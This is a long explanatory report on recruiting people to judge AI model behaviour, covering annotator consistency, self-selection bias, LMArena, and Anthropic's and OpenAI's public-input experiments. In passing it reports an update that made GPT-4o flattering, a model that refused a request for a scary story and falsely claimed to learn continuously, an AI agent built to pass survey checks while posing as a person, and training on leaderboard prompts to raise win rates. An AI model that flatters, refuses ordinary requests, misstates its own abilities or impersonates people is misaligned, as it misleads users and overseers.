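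In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half did. The paper's headline result is that filtering annotators flipped 18.6 percent of harm verdicts. In the analysis in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority's view. Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6 percent may combine these counts, in which case removing the less consistent half alone changed about 11 percent of verdicts.

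The measure of consistency is also open to doubt. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in severity. An annotator who rates a cautious question about self-injury as harmless and a graphic one as dangerous may look inconsistent because they are judging severity carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing annotators marked as inconsistent produces a better reward model.

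For representative sampling, whether people without a settled view lean towards one answer matters more than how many of them there are. In the skewed panel described earlier, 46 percent prefer X. Suppose 30 percent of each group have no real view. If they choose at random, X's share rises to about 47 percent and Y still wins, because random answers pull a result towards 50 percent but not past it. If they tend to choose the longer response, and so pick X 65 percent of the time, X's share rises to almost 52 percent and X wins. A perfectly representative panel would include people with the same habit, so it would reproduce the error.

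Recruiting different kinds of people is unlikely to make annotation more consistent, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. For the same reason, a developer could remove inconsistent annotators without much changing the panel's mix of ages, sexes or ethnic groups. In PluriHarms, the remaining panel would have taken a stricter view of harm, and neither quotas nor demographic weights would have revealed the change. A developer that screens for consistency therefore needs to publish the verdicts before and after screening, as well as the panel's demographics.

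Showing people some items twice would at least reveal how large the problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items would add about 5 percent to the cost. But repetition would not detect people who consistently understand a question differently from others. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If these interpretations differ between groups, the panel's make-up will change the result even when the groups want the same thing from a chatbot. In that case, the developer should rewrite the question before adjusting the panel.

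## What goes wrong when contributors choose themselves?

Developers sometimes use judgments from people who chose to take part rather than people they recruited. Any user can press the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer, and anyone can fill in an open comment form or vote on a public website that compares models. This can distort the result, because people who take part differ from people who don't, and some participants contribute far more than others.

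Suppose the public splits evenly between responses A and B in the abortion example, and a website invites everyone to vote on this pair and similar ones. If 1 percent of A's supporters vote but only 0.8 percent of B's do, A's supporters make up 56 percent of the voters. If they also cast an average of three votes each, while B's supporters cast two, they supply 65 percent of the votes. The website can correct for the extra votes by giving each voter equal weight, which brings A's share back to 56 percent. Equal weighting can't bring it back to 50 percent, because the website has no record of the people who didn't vote.

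### How unequal participation is

According to a popular rule of thumb, 90 percent of an online community's members only read, 9 percent contribute occasionally and 1 percent produce most of the material. The usual source is an article by Jakob Nielsen, a consultant on website usability. *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality* (2006) says only that participation "often more or less follows" this pattern. The blog post *Participation Inequality* (2008) points out that Nielsen's own figures for blogs were different, with 95 percent of people only reading, 5 percent contributing and far fewer than 1 percent writing most of the posts.

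Very little research had tested the rule before *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014) examined 63,990 registered members of support forums for problem drinking, depression, panic and smoking. The most active 1 percent wrote between 59 and 75 percent of each forum's posts, and van Mierlo concluded that the rule held. But the study divided members into groups of 1, 9 and 90 percent to match the rule, so it could test only how much each group wrote. About 19 percent of members had posted at least once, nearly twice the 10 percent expected under the rule.

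Measures of how concentrated contributions are depend heavily on who counts as a member. In Wikipedia's first ten years, the top 1 percent of editors created about 80 percent of the content, according to Purdue University's *Wikipedia's 1%* (2017), but that figure leaves out everyone who only read. Kim and Noh's *Disproportionate Voices* (2026) found that the top 10 percent of commenters wrote about half of 260 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator. *Participation in wiki communities* (Tenorio-Fornés, Arroyo and Hassan, 2022) compared more than 6,000 wikis and found that the power law researchers usually assume exaggerates how active the busiest contributors are. The ratio varies from site to site, so a developer has to measure how concentrated its own feedback is.

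Concentration matters more because heavy contributors differ from everyone else. On Naver News, a language model classified 15 percent of comments by the most active 1 percent of commenters as hateful, compared with 6 percent of those by the least active 40 percent. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* describes a four-week experiment with 520 people in six Reddit communities. People who found the discussion toxic or disrespectful were more likely to stay silent, and the most prolific commenters tended to be men with a strong interest in politics. Paying people led more of them to join in but only moderately reduced the inequality in participation.

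The best-known open channel for judging AI is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and can vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 3 million votes but tens of millions of pairings, so visitors did not vote on most comparisons. People therefore select themselves twice, first when they visit the site and again when they choose which comparisons to vote on.

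*3D Arena* (2025) describes a similar site where people compare computer-generated 3D objects. Its 8,096 users cast 123,243 votes, with a median of 8 each, and 3.7 percent of them cast more than 50. These figures don't show whether a few "super voters" dominated, though the paper takes them as evidence of broad participation. Those 300 or so people must have cast at least 12 percent of the votes, but they could have cast as much as 65 percent without changing any of the published numbers. On Polis, a consultation tool where participants write short statements and vote on one another's, most people vote on only some of the statements, so the persistent ones also supply more of the data.

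### The arithmetic of self-selection

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that self-selection causes. For each person in a population of $N$, let $G$ be 1 if they prefer response A and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be 1 if they take part and 0 otherwise. If $n$ people take part, the average of $R$ over the population is $f=n/N$.

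The product $RG$ is 1 only for people who take part and also prefer A. Dividing its population average by $f$ therefore gives the share of participants who prefer A. Subtracting the true share gives the error:

$$\text{error}=\frac{\overline{RG}}{f}-\overline{G}=\frac{\overline{RG}-\overline{R}\,\overline{G}}{f}.$$

The top of the last fraction is the covariance of $R$ and $G$, which equals their correlation, $\rho$, multiplied by their two standard deviations. Because $R$ is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Writing $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of $G$ and simplifying gives

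$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma.$$

The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly taking part is associated with preferring A. The square root shrinks as the participants become a larger fraction of the population. The last term, $\sigma$, measures how divided people are, and for a yes-or-no question it ranges from 0, when everyone agrees, to 0.5, when opinion splits evenly. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are true.

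Suppose 1 million of 230 million adults volunteer, opinion splits evenly, and the correlation between volunteering and opinion is 0.005. The square root of the ratio of non-volunteers to volunteers is $\sqrt{229}$, or about 15.1, and the standard deviation of opinion is 0.5, so the error is $0.005\times15.1\times0.5$, or 3.8 percentage points. The usual margin of error for a million people is 0.1 points, so an analyst who relied on it would greatly underestimate the error.

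To find the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, compare this with the typical error of a simple random sample, $\sigma/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{N-n}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}=\frac{1}{229}\times40{,}000\approx175.$$

The million volunteers are worth about 175 randomly chosen people.

In this example, a correlation of only 0.005 means that about 47 in every 10,000 of A's supporters take part, compared with 40 in every 10,000 of B's. A's supporters are thus about 16 percent more likely to volunteer, which could easily happen on a contested question. If a second million people volunteer with the same difference in turnout, the error stays at 3.8 points and the effective sample size at 175. More volunteers reduce the error only if the new ones come more evenly from the two sides.

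Population size also matters when people select themselves, though it hardly matters for a random sample. If 100 people volunteer in a town of 23,000, the same correlation produces an error of 3.8 points. A random sample of 100 would typically miss by 5 points, so self-selection is not the main worry there. With 230 million adults, the bias is about 76 times the typical error of a random sample of equal size. Meng calls this effect of population size the law of large populations.

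The figure of 0.005 comes from the 2016 American presidential election. Meng compared survey responses with the official results and found that Trump voters were slightly less likely to report their choice, with a correlation of about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng could make the comparison only because the official results gave the true answer. Nobody can calculate the correlation from the volunteers alone, because the data include no one who stayed away. There is no official count of how Americans want a chatbot to discuss abortion, and the correlation from the election may be too small or too large for that question.

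### A test with vaccine surveys

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three large online surveys with the government's count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it reached people | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
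| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to a sample of households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses | 4 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. The official count was imperfect, but even allowing for a 5 percent error in it, the Facebook survey was 14 to 20 points too high in May. The smallest survey had wider margins of error, which contained the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves. Ipsos, the company that ran it, also supplied internet access and tablets to panel members who had none at home.

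Both large surveys invited random samples of people, but from lists that left some people out, and most of the error came from those gaps and from who replied. The Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. This can't explain all of the error, because the Household Pulse adjusted its results for education and race and still overestimated by more than 10 points. An open comment form doesn't even invite people at random, so there is little reason to expect it to be more accurate.

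Biased data can produce a good ranking even when the levels are wrong, and a leaderboard needs only the order of the models. The Facebook survey's organisers intended it for comparing places, groups and dates. Bradley and colleagues checked how well it ranked the American states by vaccination rate, and found that the rank correlation with official figures was only 0.31 in March 2021 and rose to 0.78 in May. Without the official figures, users could not have known in March that their ranking was poor.

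### Buttons, leaderboards and interviews

LMArena tells visitors that more votes make its leaderboard more "reliable and representative". More votes make it more representative only if the new voters bring the group closer to the target population, which the site does not try to ensure. A model can also learn to please the people who vote there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that developers often receive the prompts visitors send to their models, and that training on data from the site significantly raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark.

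The quality of the votes is a separate matter. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that, in 160 comparisons, visitors agreed with experts 73 to 83 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. So most visitors seem to have voted with some care, although the experts weren't a sample of the public either. Careless votes are hard to remove because, as *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out, a bored visitor's random click often looks just like an honest choice between two equally good answers.

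Thumbs-up buttons have two problems, because users choose whether to click and a click may show only that an answer pleased them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that limited flattery. A random sample of users might also reward praise, so the episode does not prove that the people who clicked were unusual.

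The Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the largest example of volunteers judging a moral question about AI. Visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and acknowledged that most participants were male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. The general direction of the results is fairly reliable, since no demographic trait they tested reversed any of the main preferences, such as sparing more lives over fewer. Self-selection could more easily distort the exact percentages and the comparisons between countries. For example, young, educated visitors from a country where few people are online may differ from their compatriots more than such visitors do elsewhere.

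AI companies now consult very large numbers of their own customers. In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to be interviewed by an AI system about their hopes and fears for the technology. About 81,000 took part, and *What 81,000 People Want from AI* (2026) presents the results. If the target population is the general public, the sampling frame leaves out everyone who does not use Claude, including people who avoid chatbots because they distrust them. Even among users, those who enjoy talking to an AI are probably more willing to be interviewed by one. Suppose users are evenly divided between enthusiasts and sceptics, and enthusiasts are one and a half times as likely to accept. About 60% of interviewees will then be enthusiasts, whether the company conducts 800 interviews or 80,000, and that 10-point error is about as large as the typical error from a random sample of 25 users.

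### Paid online panels

Many studies of AI preferences recruit participants through companies such as Prolific, which PRISM used. These companies keep lists of people who have signed up to answer questions for money. Quotas can match the final group to the census, but every member is still a volunteer. As on Mechanical Turk, payment by the task favours speed and volume, so the same practised respondents turn up in study after study. Unlike these lists, the address-based panel in the vaccine comparison is open only to people the company invites. They can still decline, as most people invited to citizens' assemblies do.

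False answers can also make a rare opinion look common. In 2024 the Pew Research Center examined an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of American adults under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its own panel, which it recruits by post from random addresses, the figure was 3 percent. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12 percent of adults under 30 had claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Some respondents evidently say yes to almost anything. If 3 percent is the true figure for the Holocaust question, about 18 percent of respondents answering this way would be enough to produce the 20 percent. A developer looking for minority views on chatbot behaviour could easily mistake such answers for the views of a real group.

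Respondents can now also get a chatbot to answer for them. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported that about a third of the Prolific participants they surveyed admitted using a language model for help with open-ended questions. The share of answers that models wrote could be lower, since some people may have used one only occasionally or to tidy their grammar, or higher, since others may not have admitted it. The study also found that model-written answers were more uniform and more positive than human ones, particularly about social groups. A survey that collected enough of them would overstate how much the public agrees.

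Software can also complete a survey without a person. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that kept a consistent identity and imitated human typing and mouse movements. It passed 99.8 percent of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. The experiment did not measure how many such agents already answer surveys. But models have improved since, and trick questions and typing records are unlikely to catch a determined cheat. Checking that each account belongs to a real person helps against fake identities, though that person can still use a chatbot to answer the questions.

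When an annotator asks a chatbot which response is better and copies its choice, the preference data records the chatbot's judgment as a person's, and models trained on that data are again learning from other models. The panel's demographic table won't reveal this, because the annotators' ages and ethnicities can still match the census.

### What open participation does well

An open channel is a good way to find problems that its organisers have not thought of. Suppose one user in 10,000 has seen a particular failure, such as a chatbot misdescribing a small religious group's teaching on abortion. A random panel of 40 users has a 0.4 percent chance of including anyone who has seen it, and a panel of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance. Among 20,000 people who write in, the chance is 86 percent if those who have seen the failure are no more likely to write than anyone else, and it is higher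 in practice because they are more likely to. Self-selection helps here because a developer needs only one clear report to start investigating.

OpenAI uses public comments partly in this way for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), many changes have come from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and organised public consultations. The company lists confusing passages and edge cases among its reasons for revisions. A single comment can expose a contradiction between two rules, whoever wrote it. But if 70 percent of comments oppose a rule, that is weak evidence of how many users oppose it.

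Open-ended answers can also turn up options that a fixed list leaves out. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered voters no arrangement between staying in the European Union and leaving it, even if more of them might have supported one. Comparisons of two chatbot responses have the same limitation, since an annotator who dislikes both can't supply a third.

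Organisers can get such answers without letting people select themselves. Fish and colleagues asked a sample of 100 Americans to write freely about abortion policy, then used a language model to turn their answers into five statements, each meant to represent a fifth of the group. They showed the statements to a new sample of 100 people and matched each person to one. Eighty-four of them said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

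## How have AI companies recruited the public to help set model behaviour, and what came of it?

Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have each recruited about a thousand people and asked them how a chatbot should behave. Both companies have published enough detail for outsiders to trace how the answers became rules. In both projects, staff decided which answers to keep, how to combine them and how to word the results.

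### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input on AI, to train a model on principles chosen by members of the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not match on race because the company's tools did not support it.

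They also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants had to have discussed it with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had produced more spam. The researchers expected the filter to introduce little bias, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT have not recently both read about generative AI and discussed it. The panel therefore represented adults who were already following AI. Quotas for age or income could not correct this, because a 60-year-old who follows AI news counts toward the same quota as one who doesn't.

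Participants used a version of Polis, voting "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They had to vote on 30 before adding their own. They did not discuss the statements with one another, as participants in Meta's deliberative forums did. Altogether they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, which is actually the number of votes per submitted statement.)

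Staff had already influenced what participants saw by writing 21 examples of suitable statements, seven of them based on the 58 principles Anthropic was using to train Claude. Huang and colleagues thought these examples were unlikely to have affected the outcome, because they made up a small part of the final pool of statements. Yet at least nine of the 75 principles in the finished constitution repeat the wording of an example, and five of those come from examples based on Anthropic's principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* reports that the public constitution and Anthropic's own overlap by roughly half, and illustrates the overlap with a principle about rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment. That principle began as one of the staff's examples. Participants evidently approved of it, since they voted for it, but they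 might not have thought of it themselves.

Staff then cut the 1,127 statements to 275. They removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and rewrote some to save them. Most of these changes were probably uncontroversial, but staff also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that the model could not report anything. People disagree about whether it is right for an AI system to inform on its users, and the technical reason for removing the statement no longer holds for AI agents that can send email.

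### Group-aware consensus

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. An algorithm first sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted, without using their demographics. In this experiment it found two groups. The score for a statement $s$ is the product of the estimated agreement rates in each group:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=P(\text{agree}\mid \text{group A},s)\times P(\text{agree}\mid \text{group B},s).$$

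The cut-off was 0.723. A statement that 86 percent of each group supported would score 0.74 and pass. One that 90 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B supported would score 0.45 and fail, even though 70 percent of all participants would support it if the groups were the same size. The scoring is meant to stop a majority from imposing rules that a minority rejects.

Because the formula ignores the size of the groups, getting each group's proportion exactly right matters less than it does for an average. If 95 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B support a statement, its score is 0.475 whether group B makes up half the panel or a tenth of it. But every group still needs enough members for the algorithm to detect it. If group B were a tenth of the panel and the algorithm failed to separate it from group A, the score would be the overall agreement rate, 90.5 percent, and the statement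 would pass. The formula would protect Black Americans, for example, only if their votes formed a distinct cluster.

The number of groups also affects whether a statement passes. With three groups instead of two, a statement with 86 percent support in each would score 0.64 and fail.

The cut-off of 0.723 came from the length of Anthropic's own constitution. Staff counted 95 distinct ideas in it and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length so that the training method, which they had not changed, would be likely to work. This was a sensible engineering reason, but it was unrelated to how much agreement a rule should need. The median statement scored 0.70, about 0.02 below the cut-off.

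There were too few votes to support such a fine distinction. Statements received at most 139 votes each on average, or about 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. For a statement with 86 percent support in both groups, sampling error alone gives its score a margin of about ±0.10. Another 1,002 people drawn the same way would probably have produced a noticeably different list.

Huang and colleagues took the high agreement as evidence of common ground on how chatbots should behave. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by 75 percentage points. But hardly anyone would oppose many of the statements, such as "AI should be respectful". Two of the staff's examples were about whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights or the reverse, and both were left out for lack of consensus. The staff's examples on free speech and on marginalised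 communities are also missing from the final list. Selecting for consensus tends to exclude the questions on which the choice of contributors matters most.

The public constitution calls for "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", which favours response A in the abortion example. People who disagree about abortion can still agree that a chatbot should not take sides. The constitution is less useful when two of its principles conflict, because participants never ranked them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

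### From statements to instructions

Three staff members then independently merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain influence merely because several people had submitted it. They settled their differences by discussion. Ten statements about objectivity became four, for example. Anthropic's own constitution did not limit repetition in this way and used the word "harmless" six times. In the public version, public support determined whether an idea was included but not how much it counted in training.

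Finally, staff turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This changed a request for an acceptable minimum of a quality into a request for as much of it as possible. The finished constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary". When researchers asked the resulting model for a very scary story about death, it refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Participants who wanted an unthreatening chatbot probably did not want it to refuse requests for scary stories.

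Another principle favoured responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied that it was designed to learn continuously. The participants may have wanted a system that improved, but training on written responses could only teach the model to say that it did.

### What the public constitution changed

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution, keeping the other training data and settings the same. Both models had also learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, so the public constitution supplemented the judgments of hired annotators.

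The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a social bias test, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which the public constitution mentioned and Anthropic's did not.

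More surprisingly, training on principles from a roughly representative group made the model's answers less like those of Americans on OpinionQA, the set of Pew poll questions described earlier. Its similarity scores were 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the lower scores don't count against the experiment, since people who hold opinions may still want a chatbot that doesn't give any. Similarity to public opinion would then be a poor test of whether a model follows the public's rules.

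Hired raters in the United States also compared the models, 500 times for each pair. The researchers converted the raters' choices into Elo scores, a system from chess in which more wins produce a higher score. For helpfulness, the public model scored 6 and the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 8, a difference well within the margin of error. On a second measure they scored 0 and 22, but the paper labels this measure inconsistently. The researchers call it "harmfulness" in a table, which would make the public model safer, and "harmlessness" in the text, which would make it less safe. In the text they also interpret the gap as a difference in helpfulness. "Harmlessness" fits the method better, because raters chose the response they preferred. In that case, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution did slightly better. A 22-point gap corresponds to winning about 53 percent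 of comparisons, and the researchers describe it as only just statistically significant.

The Collective Intelligence Project calls the experiment a success in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, citing the lower bias and otherwise equal performance. The experiment shows that a working model can be trained on public input without damaging its abilities. It can't show that representative recruitment improved the model, because no second panel of, say, university graduates wrote a constitution for comparison. The public constitution also differed from Anthropic's in length, topics and style. More than half of the public principles encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's focus on discouraging bad behaviour, and that difference alone might have changed the results. No one directly measured how well either model followed its principles. Anthropic kept the decision on whether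 to use any of the public principles in Claude.

### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI began by awarding 10 outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, grants of $100,000 to develop and test democratic ways of setting rules for AI (*Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to view models' behaviour more favourably. Many also found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so the results of a single consultation may soon be out of date.

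The Collective Dialogues team looked for rules with support across American political parties. Every guideline it produced, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72 percent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. That is broad agreement by the usual standards of politics, but whether it counts as consensus depends on the formula used. A guideline with exactly 72 percent support in each of the three groups would score only 0.37 on group-aware consensus, about half of what Anthropic's experiment required.

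After the grants, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to bring public input into its own models. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said that early findings had directly informed some changes to the Model Spec. It did not identify the changes, and it acknowledged that the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

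A fuller study, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), followed in August. It reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the world's adults. Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that staff had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four AI-written responses and explained their choices, in their own language if they preferred.

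OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with participants' about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from human preference data, so it might have ranked the responses much as people do even without the Model Spec. Having the model rank them without seeing the document would have tested this, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. The average also depends on the prompts staff chose, since a larger share of disputed prompts would have lowered it.

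### How rankings became rules

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements between participants and the Model Spec into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in these disagreements, drafted new wording, and kept the drafts that improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not read the responses of a much larger group.

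OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and risks that would not be visible in individual conversations, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains both root-level rules and defaults that users or developers can override. Staff were less willing to change rules near the top of this hierarchy, so public input had the most influence over the defaults.

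Two summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), list some of the outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any topic for a broad audience. It did not adopt two proposals for more permissive rules, although both had considerable support among participants. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences, which the company considered too risky. The other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, which it said was consistent with its existing intentions but needed more research and better safeguards.

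These refusals are defensible, because someone comparing four responses to a single prompt has no reason to think about the effects of a political campaign sending a million tailored messages. But OpenAI designed a study in which participants judged isolated responses without considering such effects. Its staff could then set aside a popular view because participants had not considered the wider risks. A panel that had heard the arguments about manipulation might have agreed with the staff, which would have given the restriction public support.

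### Recording the reasons

In January 2026 OpenAI published more data from the August study. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the criteria participants used to judge responses. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. Language models then removed unclear or irrelevant criteria, leaving about 15,000 across 986 prompts.

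The full dataset includes conflicting criteria. On the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the chatbot should leave out religious commentary under one criterion and give the Islamic context under another. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that a language model and human reviewers considered compatible. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. The selected criteria can also still be in tension. For a parent who wanted help explaining to a child the family's beliefs about being gay, the core criteria are that the chatbot should keep a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones.

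The researchers scored each criterion in the full dataset by multiplying its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants did not see the criteria that others had written, so each participant-written criterion had only one rating, from its author. A criterion that its author rated +10 therefore scored the same as one that 16 people rated +5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A different formula could have given the 16 people much more weight without any change in who took part.

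The criteria partly capture people's preferences. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts, and a typical participant preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, on about 75 percent of comparisons. The research on annotators' demographics also found that a group's verdict was easier to predict than one person's.

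### Who decided what

The table shows who made the main decisions in Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's August 2025 study.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What to ask about | Participants, after seeing staff examples | Staff |
| Which statements or responses were better | Participants | Participants |
| Which answers to set aside | Staff | Staff, who focused on widely shared views |
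| How to combine the answers | Staff, with a formula from Polis | Staff and AI models |
| How to word the rules | Staff | Staff and AI models |
| Whether the wording matched what participants meant | Staff | Staff and AI models |
| Whether to use the rules in products | Company | Company |

Recruiting a representative panel can only make the panel's own decisions more representative. If staff choose the prompts or set the cut-off, better recruitment will not correct a bias in those choices. Staff have to do some of this work, because a thousand people can't jointly edit a document and a developer remains responsible for the safety of its product. But they can disclose their decisions. Anthropic's researchers released the anonymised votes and their code, so outsiders can test other cut-offs, and OpenAI released the full set of criteria alongside its shortened version.

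Outsiders find it harder to trace public input in the rules now in force. In March 2026 OpenAI said that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec and that staff from several departments approve the final text. It did not say which rules came from public consultations.

Companies could also show participants the finished rules and ask whether they still agree. Huang and colleagues describe no such step, and OpenAI acknowledges not checking its final proposals with participants. The Collective Dialogues team combined AI with steps such as a final vote, and found that the public still regarded the process as trustworthy and legitimate. Finding the participants again need not be hard, since 685 of OpenAI's original group of about 1,000 returned for the follow-up study.

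## Which characteristics should a panel be matched on?

Anthropic matched its participants to the American population on age, gender, income and region, but its screening still left a panel of people who already followed AI. Organisers can match a panel on only a few characteristics. A good characteristic predicts both people's judgments on the questions at issue and who takes part. Reliable population figures for it must also exist, people must disclose it truthfully, and the public must regard it as a fair basis for allocating places.

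### What matching can correct

Suppose half of all adults are wary of AI, but only 30 percent of volunteers are. If 70 percent of wary people and 40 percent of everyone else want a chatbot to give a cautious answer, true support is 55 percent, but an unmatched panel will show 49 percent on average. A quota that gives wary people half the places removes this 6-point error, as long as the wary people who volunteer think like those who don't.

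The error is the 20-point skew multiplied by the 30-point gap in opinion, as in the earlier formula for a panel's make-up, so a quota corrects nothing if either the skew or the gap is zero. In POPQUORN, for example, people with and without degrees gave offensive comments ratings that did not differ detectably. A quota on education would have made that panel look more like the country without much changing its ratings.

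Matching also reduces the luck of the draw, even if everyone who receives an invitation accepts. Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019), in *No Stratification Without Representation*, studied how much. Suppose group $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the population, a share $p_i$ of that group holds some opinion, and $p$ is the share of the whole population that holds it. Leaving aside the rounding of places to whole people, proportional places for each group remove this fraction of the variance in how many panel members hold the opinion:

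$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(p_i-p)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

For the wary and unwary groups, matching removes 9 percent of the variance, so a matched panel of 40 is about as accurate as a random panel of 44. Benadè and colleagues give an example in which the groups differ far more, an opinion held by 90 percent of women and 10 percent of men. Matching on gender then removes 64 percent of the variance, so a matched panel of 20 is as accurate as a random panel of about 56.

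Real opinions rarely divide so neatly. The researchers simulated panels of 50 from American survey data. One of them, who had not seen the answers to the test questions, sorted respondents by hand into many small groups based on demographics and some of their opinions. Matching on these groups worked clearly better than matching on gender and race alone. Before rounding, it reduced the variance by 14.9 percent on a question about income inequality but only 3.7 percent on one about spending on parks. Telling the sorter the topic in advance improved the results on one question and made them slightly worse on another, so even a well-informed guess about which traits matter can be wrong.

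Matching rarely does harm. Benadè and colleagues proved that, with suitable rounding, it increases the variance by at most a negligible amount, even when the chosen trait has nothing to do with the opinion. Their proof assumes that everyone selected takes part. Quotas also prevent imbalances that would embarrass the organisers. According to Equality by Lot's *Paper* (2019), a blog post on this research, about 15 percent of purely random panels for Ireland's 99-member Citizens' Assembly would have had 45 women or fewer.

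### Applying the tests

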